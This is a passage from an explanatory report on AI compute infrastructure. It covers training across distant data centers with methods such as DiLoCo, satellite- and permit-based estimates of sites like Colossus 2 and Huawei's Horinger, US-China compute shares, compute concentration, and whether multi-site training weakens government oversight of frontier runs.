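| 48 Pb/s (Meta, high end) | 0.05 s | 1% |

At 400 Tb/s, the 100-day run would take about 160 days if nothing overlapped. Staying within the original limit would restrict the model to about 5 trillion parameters. That is still more than twice the 2 trillion of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025. Meta's figures suggest 6 Pb/s is within reach of a large company, at least over shorter distances.

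The cost estimate is probably too low because it omits the optical modules at the ends of the fibres. With 7,500 wavelengths on each of 23 links and a module at each end, the ring would need 345,000 modules. If each cost $5,000, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would then cost a little over 2% as much as the buildings, which is still a small price for access to 10 GW.

**Link failures** would interrupt the run, but a single cut need not stop it for long. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, write that ordinary routing protocols can take several seconds to detect a failed link and recover. In the 10 GW design, the run would lose one or two updates in that time. They propose adding a protocol that detects failures within milliseconds. One cut turns the ring into a line that still connects all 23 sites, though a second would split them into two separate groups. With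 one cut, the sites can pass gradients towards the middle of the line, adding them up along the way, and then send the total back out, with about the same traffic on each link as before.

Lost packets may cause more trouble than cut cables. Epoch AI expects about one damaged packet per exchange and assumes that the network resends only that packet, which takes about a millisecond. But the usual protocol between AI servers also resends everything sent after the lost packet. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as within a building. They simulated a training run on 100,000 GPUs and raised the delay of each link from 50 microseconds to one millisecond, the delay over about 200 km of fibre. The time per update rose by 7% with no packet loss and by 30% when the network lost one packet in 5,000.

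The average link in the 10 GW design is 209 km long, so the simulated delay is realistic. The percentages depend on the job and may be smaller for one that spends 4.8 seconds on each update. Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data over very long links, so that the receiver can reconstruct lost packets without retransmission.

### What companies have done so far

The table lists the main known cases. Microsoft's entry is a network built for training across distant sites, and the company has not published results from a run on it.

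| Model or network | Distance between sites | Scale | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | not public | several sites | none |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | not public | several clusters | none |
| Meta, Llama 4 | about 10 km or more | over 100,000 GPUs | "high", no figure |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B | about 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | over 96% of one site |
| Google DeepMind, 12-billion-parameter model | four US regions | not stated | none for speed |
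| Microsoft, Fairwater | about 1,100 km | two large campuses | none |

Google trained the first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 TPUs, according to Lockwood. Each group held one copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients within and between data centers. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that neither company has disclosed the exact distances between its sites, so these runs are weak evidence for training over hundreds of kilometers.

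Nvidia's test is the best published evidence for such distances. The company first trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The share of the GPUs' peak speed that went into training fell from 51% to 49%, according to NVIDIA. The GPUs exchanged gradients in three steps:

1. Within each data center, the GPUs add up their gradients, and each GPU keeps the local total for one slice of the model.
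2. Each GPU adds its slice to the matching slice from the other data center.
3. The GPUs within each data center share the finished slices.

The long link therefore carries one set of gradients per site, however many GPUs the site has. The software also sends the data in small pieces while the GPUs are still computing. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) found in simulation that the delay over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce this overlap.

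The test was far smaller than the 10 GW design. Its model had less than a two-hundredth of the parameters, and each site had 1,536 GPUs, while the smallest site in the design would have about 110,000. NVIDIA didn't report the link's bandwidth, so it is hard to estimate how the result would change with a larger model.

Meta has worked at a much larger scale but over shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and, since Llama 4, has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. The links between buildings have between a third and an eighth of the bandwidth that the GPUs could use, which is enough because only 11.3% of the traffic leaves a building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), also from Meta, describes the same principle of keeping each copy of the model within one building, so that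 only the exchange between copies crosses the slower links.

To prepare for longer distances, Meta built a test system with spools of up to 500 km of fibre. Li and colleagues cut the bandwidth between two clusters to a sixteenth and compared keeping a full copy of the model at each site with splitting the layers of a single copy between sites. Full copies were 28% faster for a model without experts, but splitting the layers was 49% faster for a model with 128 experts. Adding experts adds parameters, so full copies have more gradients to exchange, while the activations that pass from one layer to the next stay the same size.

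The model in the 10 GW design has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so it produces many gradients relative to its computation. If bandwidth proved scarce, dividing the layers among sites might work better than the data parallelism Epoch AI chose. But the sites would have to exchange activations many times per update, and this method was more sensitive to lost packets in the same simulations.

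Microsoft has built a network for training over long distances that links its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that distance one way through fibre. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the US in a year.

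In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft also says the network can be used to assign different kinds of work to different sites, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production. The sites could therefore contribute to one model without sharing a pretraining run.

### Exchanging updates less often

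Sites with slower links can train separately for a while and combine their results only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, for example 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is called an outer gradient.
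4. The sites average their outer gradients, use the average to update the shared weights, and continue from there.

With M sites, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

where θ<sub>old</sub> is the shared set of weights and θ<sub>m</sub> the weights at site m after its H steps. The sites could simply move to the average of their weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one.

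With H = 500, the sites exchange 500 times less data. In the 10 GW design, they would synchronize every 40 minutes instead of every 4.8 seconds. If the exchange could run in the background throughout those 40 minutes, it would need 480 Gb/s, less than the capacity of one of the 7,500 wavelengths in the original design.

While the sites train alone, their weights drift apart, and averaging them produces a somewhat worse model than training a single model on all the text with the same amount of computing. Epoch AI cites a finding that going from one group of machines to eight is equivalent to dividing computing power by 1.5. Epoch extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single cluster. On the same trend, the 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much, so the 100-day run would take about 180 days. Ordinary data parallelism would take 105 days at 6 Pb/s and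 160 days at 400 Tb/s. The extrapolation to 23 sites is crude, but it shows why a company that can afford fast fibre may prefer to install it.

In the original method, the sites send all their weights at once and wait, so they still need a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the weights into fragments, sends them one after another while training continues, and rounds each value to four bits. Together, these changes reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

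Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of machines trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program waits briefly for late groups, then averages whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can rejoin later with the current weights.

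The team simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year, so some chip would fail about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the comparison shows that loosely connected groups can be useful even inside a single site.

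Model quality fell only slightly in these tests. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks when trained in eight groups with no failures, compared with 70.1 with ordinary training. Decoupled DiLoCo reports similar results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. These small drops may still be compatible with the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI cites, because a model trained with a third less computing could score only slightly lower on such benchmarks. The tested models were also far smaller than frontier models.

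Google DeepMind (2026) then trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, about a millionth of the bandwidth in the 10 GW design. At 16 bits per value, sending all the weights would take 38 to 96 seconds. If the weights were split into 24 fragments, as in the team's other experiments, each fragment would take 1.6 to 4 seconds.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's synchronization as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow machines. To address these weaknesses, it lets groups of machines synchronize only approximately. The method was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters.

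Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, studied how good the fibre link has to be. Operators normally design such links to work 99.999% of the time. In simulations over 1,000 km, training still worked well when a link was down for 2% of the synchronization rounds. Relaxing the reliability requirement added only 6% more updates per second, while sending about 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the rate. The main results come from a tiny network with 22,000 parameters. In a single short run with a 70-million-parameter language model, even one bit per value was enough, but nobody knows whether this holds late in training.

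Meta does not yet use methods of this kind in production. Li and colleagues considered only methods that are mathematically equivalent to training on one cluster, because others would make the models harder to develop and debug. A frontier run costs so much that even a small, unpredictable loss of quality could outweigh the savings on fibre.

### Training on volunteers' machines

Many people associate decentralized training with volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" for this kind of training and "distributed" for training by a single company that links its own sites. The distinction also matters for government oversight. Both kinds use similar algorithms, but volunteers have much slower connections and far fewer chips.

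A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI. Low-communication methods make training smaller models feasible. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and 8 bits per value. Its contributors trained separately for 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

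Other projects split the model itself among the machines, so no volunteer needs enough memory to hold all of it. This approach works better for larger models, because doubling a layer's width doubles the activations the machines must exchange but quadruples the arithmetic. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time communicating. The company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way after compressing the activations up to a hundredfold.

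Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably will not stop volunteers from training much larger models, but that they are unlikely to gather enough computing power to match frontier runs this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest volunteer pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest company runs. The computing used had been growing about 20-fold a year for volunteer runs and 5-fold for frontier runs, so volunteers would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

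A shortage of chips would probably be the first limit on the growth of volunteer training. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at its peak, and 100 days at that rate would be enough to train a 2023 model like GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison, since its equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a 1 GW AI site. But Bitcoin pays participants directly for their computing, and AI projects would need a similar incentive to attract as much hardware. Researchers are still developing the methods. *Agora* (2026), for example, describes pretraining runs that anyone can join over the internet.

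### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers never exchange gradients with each other, so they can be far from the trainers and from one another. They often use weights two to five updates old, which gives the next weights time to arrive.

Generating answers also takes up a large part of the work. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that volunteers helped train, generating answers took four times as much computing as training, according to Epoch AI. If a 10 GW run had the same split, only 2 GW would need to be in a tightly connected cluster. The other 8 GW could be spread across many smaller sites, each large enough to run a full copy of the model.

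*TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement with trainers in one data center and machines that generate answers in another. At first, every copy of the 9-billion-parameter model fetched its new weights over the slow link between the two. In the improved version, only one copy did so, then passed the weights to the others over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds. This cut the time for a full training step from 68 to 60 seconds. The test used only 24 GPUs, but the method should save more at a larger site, where more copies can share one transfer.

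Developers already do a growing share of their training this way. Epoch AI expects that a 10 GW cluster would spend much of its computing on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. It chose a pure pretraining run as the hardest case. A company could therefore make good use of distant sites even if pretraining across them proved inefficient.

### Why companies may still prefer one large site

A single site is simpler to run. Long links add points of failure, and engineers have to schedule work, save copies of the model and find faults across many locations. A developer also needs permits for every site and for the fibre between them. With 23 sites, it would have to deal with 23 local governments, at a time when many have begun to restrict data centers.

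One large cluster can also support more training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works within one site, but some methods need fast links between all the chips. If researchers found a better training method that relied on heavy communication, the owner of a spread-out cluster could not fully use it.

Together, the sites would also strain the grid. In the 10 GW design, GPUs at all 23 sites would pause for a fifth of a second about every five seconds, unless they could exchange data while computing. These pauses would make power demand rise and fall at about 0.2 Hz across much of the eastern US. Some utilities already limit swings in this frequency range, so every site would need batteries or another way to smooth its load.

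Smaller sites are easier to supply with power, and the developer can add more once the first ones are full. Epoch AI expects companies to make single sites as large as they can and to link sites only when they have no better option. Above 10 GW, it expects them to prefer several linked sites of up to a few gigawatts each.

Microsoft's plans fit this pattern. The company is linking its campuses over more than 1,000 km, but it also plans to expand its Wisconsin campus to several gigawatts.

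## Where is AI compute located today, and how is that known?

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, and the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Much of what is publicly known about individual sites comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers count cooling fans on satellite images and read building permits. Their database covers just under half of the world's AI compute. It shows much more about where the chips are than about who uses them.

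### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and social media, and finds others by accident. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, its researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers there.

In satellite images, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China, the substation is often indoors, with only the cables visible. Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. A data center needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit documents show the number of generators and the capacity of each. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power.

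Because a site has to get rid of its heat, its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

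The overhead is there because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which do not count as IT power.

For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is close to the figure implied by a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies 212 MW under an industry convention that three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling.

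Chip counts give more reliable estimates, but companies seldom publish them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that SpaceX did so in the filing for its stock market listing, which describes a first cluster at Colossus 2 with about 110,000 Nvidia processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to mean the power of the GPU servers and adds its usual 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 MW. Satellite images from the month before the cluster started showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW.

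For most sites, the researchers have to estimate the number of chips from the site's power instead. They assume that a company fills a new building with the chips it bought about a quarter earlier. A Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, for example, probably holds Nvidia B200s. They then divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment.

### How large the errors are

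Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the true value is probably between 714 and 1,400 MW.

The researchers compare several kinds of evidence where they can. For OpenAI's Abilene campus they had six, including substations, cooling units and gas turbines. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and they settled on 147 MW.

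Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not work on them.

Estimates of compute are less certain than estimates of power because they also depend on guessing which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on 6 November Epoch cut its estimate of the compute at Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had concluded that the site held far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips than it had thought, and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s, a much weaker chip designed for the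 Chinese market.

Outsiders have few ways to check these numbers. SemiAnalysis has its own model based on satellite images but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### What the database leaves out

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. By 3 December its estimate was 46%. Epoch calculates these percentages by comparing the compute at the tracked sites with a world total based on chip sales. Both numbers are uncertain, so the 3 December estimate has a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

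Epoch AI's database mainly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete. It therefore leaves out many smaller and older data centers, which together could hold a lot of chips. Most of the tracked sites are in the US, where many local governments put permits online. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries to balance its coverage, but this only partly corrects the bias toward the US.

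### The largest sites at the end of November 2026

At the end of November 2026, the database listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Including cooling and losses, they could draw 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand. The table shows the five largest. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Site | Location | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
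|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

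New Carlisle ranks second in power but third in compute, because its Amazon Trainium chips do less arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia chips at the other sites.

The ranking was different a few weeks earlier. On 6 November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. It has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 MW. The two sites now differ by 20%, which is less than the typical error, so their order is uncertain.

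Figures for a single site can also jump within days. In the Epoch AI changelog, the figure for Abilene rose from 421 to 824 MW between 28 October and 1 November. The researchers first revised their earlier estimate and then recorded further construction progress, so the increase does not mean that the campus doubled in size that week.

Texas has the most tracked sites, with 15. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. The number of sites in a state is a poor guide to their size, since four of the five largest are outside Texas. Epoch AI notes that many new sites in the Midwest and South are close to major power infrastructure and fibre networks. Some depend on equipment across a state border. For example, xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

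### How the US and China compare

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 75% of AI compute was in the US and 15% in China as of March 2025, with only marginal shares in the UK, Germany and Japan. The estimate used public data on about 500 systems, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believed that the shares were still broadly representative, but warned that they could change dramatically as the industry grew.

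Newer estimates mostly group chips by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up all of these sources:

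| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The two estimates agree where they overlap. ChinaTalk counts 1.16 million H100e from Huawei's chips and legal foreign purchases, just under 6% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

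Adding the smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese manufacturers brings the compute inside China to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. Adding the chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely brings the compute available to them to 14%. The estimates for smuggled and remote chips are by far the most uncertain. News of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

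A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is correct within an order of magnitude. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations, which is close to the 1.8 million above, but only 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

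China's share of AI compute also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 5% in H100 equivalents (H100e) but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Comparing countries by gigawatts therefore more than doubles China's apparent share of computing capacity.

It is hard to tell whether China's share has fallen since March 2025. Pilz and colleagues counted large systems by location, while Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so the drop from 15% to 5% is partly due to the change in method. Epoch AI does find, using one method throughout, that the share owned by Chinese companies has decreased over time.

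### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China and shows how researchers can estimate compute without the owner's help. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began with high-resolution satellite images of three zones, all containing nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone and counted four buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

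Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also looked for signs that the four buildings were running. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and a spinning fan appears in a different position in each one. By August 2026, three of the buildings seemed to be operating. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. Allowing for this, Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings use 170 MW.

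Finally, Cottier and Bye estimated which chips fill the racks, using Huawei's sales and assuming four months between sale and installation. They got about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the site would hold about 11% of all 910C chips Huawei sold by March 2026, which is plausible.

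Horinger has about 5.5% of the compute of Colossus 2. This is lower than the 7% given earlier because Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have less than 10%. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt and Abilene has 1,240, so Horinger would need 2.6 times as much power as Abilene to match its compute. That ratio is close to the ratio between China's share of gigawatts and its share of H100e.

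Other Chinese sites are unlikely to be much larger. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center regions and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of these was Wuhu, but Epoch AI put it at 53,000 H100e in its 6 November changelog, well below Horinger.

The shortage of advanced chips is probably the main reason. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, as Huawei.

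### Malaysia, Europe and the Gulf

Malaysia has a much larger site than any Cottier and Bye found in China. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts a campus in Johor at 473 MW and 584,000 H100e in October 2026, seven times as much compute as Horinger. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. ChinaTalk writes that projects in Southeast Asia make up the largest share of the compute Chinese companies use abroad, and names a cluster in Johor built by Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the biggest uncertainty.

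ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use these foreign chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This would be true if a run had to combine the foreign chips with chips in China. But if all the chips for a run are in one foreign cluster, their distance from the developer's office hardly matters.

Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, mostly in the Nordic countries, and expects about 2 GW by the end of 2026. If so, the Johor campus has about a quarter as much capacity as all of Europe. The European figure comes from a list of public projects of at least 10 MW. Companies have only announced some of these projects, and the list may miss AI chips in ordinary data centers.

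The Gulf's importance so far comes mostly from its plans. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 3.5 GW for Saudi Arabia, but these figures are for announced projects, not operating capacity. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places for data centers. The ranking is based on a model of the returns on new data centers, so it does not show how many chips the UAE already has.

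### Owners and users are often different companies

A map of sites does not show who controls the chips. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, but OpenAI uses them. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, which are for Anthropic's use. In August 2026, SpaceXAI shared Colossus 2 with Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, and the coding company Cursor. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1.

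Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Much of the five companies' compute is in the US, but they also have data centers abroad, so the 71% figure doesn't measure how much of the world's AI compute is located in the US.

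Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, other cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose ads and posts for social media. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100e, or 10% to 15% of the total. Its share depends on how many of the chips sold were already running, which would be about 16 million H100e if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

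It is also hard to tell from a site's size what its chips are used for. A company can divide them among many jobs or use them to answer users' questions instead of training models. For example, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in Inner Mongolia but does not currently plan to use them for training, according to TechNode (2026).

### How concentrated is AI compute?

Colossus 2 has 7.9% of the IT power of all 99 tracked sites. The five largest sites together have 4,419 MW, or 28%.

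The effective number of sites combines their sizes into one figure:

N<sub>eff</sub> = 1 / (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²)

where s<sub>i</sub> is the share of site i in the total. If all 99 sites were the same size, the result would be 99, and if one site had everything, it would be 1. The sizes of the top five and the overall total are enough to set limits. If the other 94 sites were all the same size, the effective number would be 45. If the remaining power were in as few sites as possible, each no larger than Fairwater Atlanta, it would be 22. The tracked compute is therefore as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 22 to 45 sites.

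Including the missing sites would make the shares smaller. If the database covers 46% of the world's power as well as its compute, the five largest sites have 13% of the total and Colossus 2 has 3.7%. The table shows these shares across the range of possible coverage.

| Coverage | World total | Largest site | Five largest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52 GW | 2.4% | 8% |
| 46% | 34 GW | 3.7% | 13% |
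| 79% | 20 GW | 6.3% | 22% |

The last row is unlikely, because Europe 2031 put the world's capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, and capacity has grown since. The data centers missing from the database also tend to have older chips, which use more power for the same compute, so the database probably covers less than 46% of the world's power.

These shares are accurate only if Epoch AI has not missed any of the largest sites. An unknown site would need more than 636 MW to enter the top five, and would have cost about $24 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Such a site would be very hard to hide in the US because it needs permits, a large substation and acres of cooling equipment. Researchers could more easily overlook one or misjudge its size in countries with fewer public records.

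The result also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings together if they share a chip owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. It lists Colossus 1 and 2 separately, although both are in Memphis and together would have more than 9% of the tracked power.

Individual developers' compute is far more geographically concentrated than the industry's as a whole. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had at least a million H100e, about 500,000 of them at New Carlisle. The two Colossus sites held about 550,000 of xAI's 600,000 to 700,000 H100e. An event that barely affected the world's total could therefore have removed about half of Anthropic's compute or most of xAI's.

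### Outages and attacks

If a fire or an attack destroyed several of the main transformers at a gigawatt campus, the owner might wait years for new ones, given the delivery times described earlier. If the same chips were spread over ten sites, a similar event at one site would affect only about a tenth of them.

The distance between sites matters as well as their number. Sites that rely on the same grid or gas pipeline, or are hit by the same storm, can fail together even if they have different owners. In July 2026, for example, a fault in Virginia disconnected many data centers.

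Spreading a training run across several sites makes it more reliable only if the remaining sites can continue when one is unavailable, as in Decoupled DiLoCo. Suppose each site is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design are working is then 0.99<sup>23</sup>, or 79%. A run that needed every site at every step would be stopped about a fifth of the time, compared with 1% on a single site.

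Spreading a training run across many sites would make the developer less vulnerable to losing one, but would also make its model easier to steal. In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model, so a thief needs to break into only one. A company with 23 sites would have to protect all of them to the same standard, as well as the fibre between them.

### Would multi-site training weaken oversight?

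Governments that want to regulate the training of advanced models need to know who has enough compute for it. If a frontier run requires a campus of several gigawatts, few developers could do one, and their buildings would be visible in satellite images. Some people worry that this would change if developers could train across many smaller sites, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

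Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use compute to regulate AI, told Transformer that these fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses, and sharing those records would prevent anyone from hiding a large run by splitting it among providers. Each site would still be too large to keep secret, and joining the sites for pretraining would require major fibre construction that is also easy to notice.

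Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, while the five largest sites have perhaps 13%. Splitting a training run among more sites makes each site smaller but doesn't add owners.

But much of the information that Heim and Pilz rely on is not yet available to governments. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none answered. A US rule proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but the government has not implemented it. ChinaTalk argues for such a rule because officials otherwise cannot tell how well export controls work. Satellite images show a campus in Johor with 584,000 H100e, but they don't show who owns the chips.

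Small sites can also be more capable than they look. A 100 MW site with current Nvidia chips has about 120,000 H100e, several times the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Such a site would only just reach Epoch AI's usual threshold in the US. A developer could therefore train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 at an inconspicuous site without a long-distance network. This is not an option for the largest models, because their compute needs keep growing.

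Transformer acknowledges that reinforcement learning is harder to oversee than pretraining. The machines that generate answers don't need a huge campus or unusually fast fibre, so satellite images and construction permits would reveal less about a run spread over many small sites. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that experts did not yet have a good understanding of how this kind of training would develop. A company would still have to buy or rent the chips, so regulators would depend more on sales records and cloud contracts than on satellite images.

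## How do forecasters project the size of the largest clusters?

Some forecasters extend past growth, and others calculate how large a cluster the supply of power, chips and money will allow. Their estimates for 2030 range from 1 GW for a single campus to 45 GW for a network of campuses. At the end of November 2026, the largest site had about 1.2 GW of IT power. The largest site under construction should reach 2.3 GW in 2028, about half of what recent growth implies.

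### From gigawatts to training compute

All these forecasts rest on one equation. The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × S × U × T

where N is the number of chips, S the peak speed of each chip, U the utilization (the share of peak speed that goes into training) and T the duration in seconds. Power limits the number of chips. If a site has power P and each chip needs p, including its share of cooling and other equipment, then N can be at most P / p, and

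C ≤ P × (S / p) × U × T

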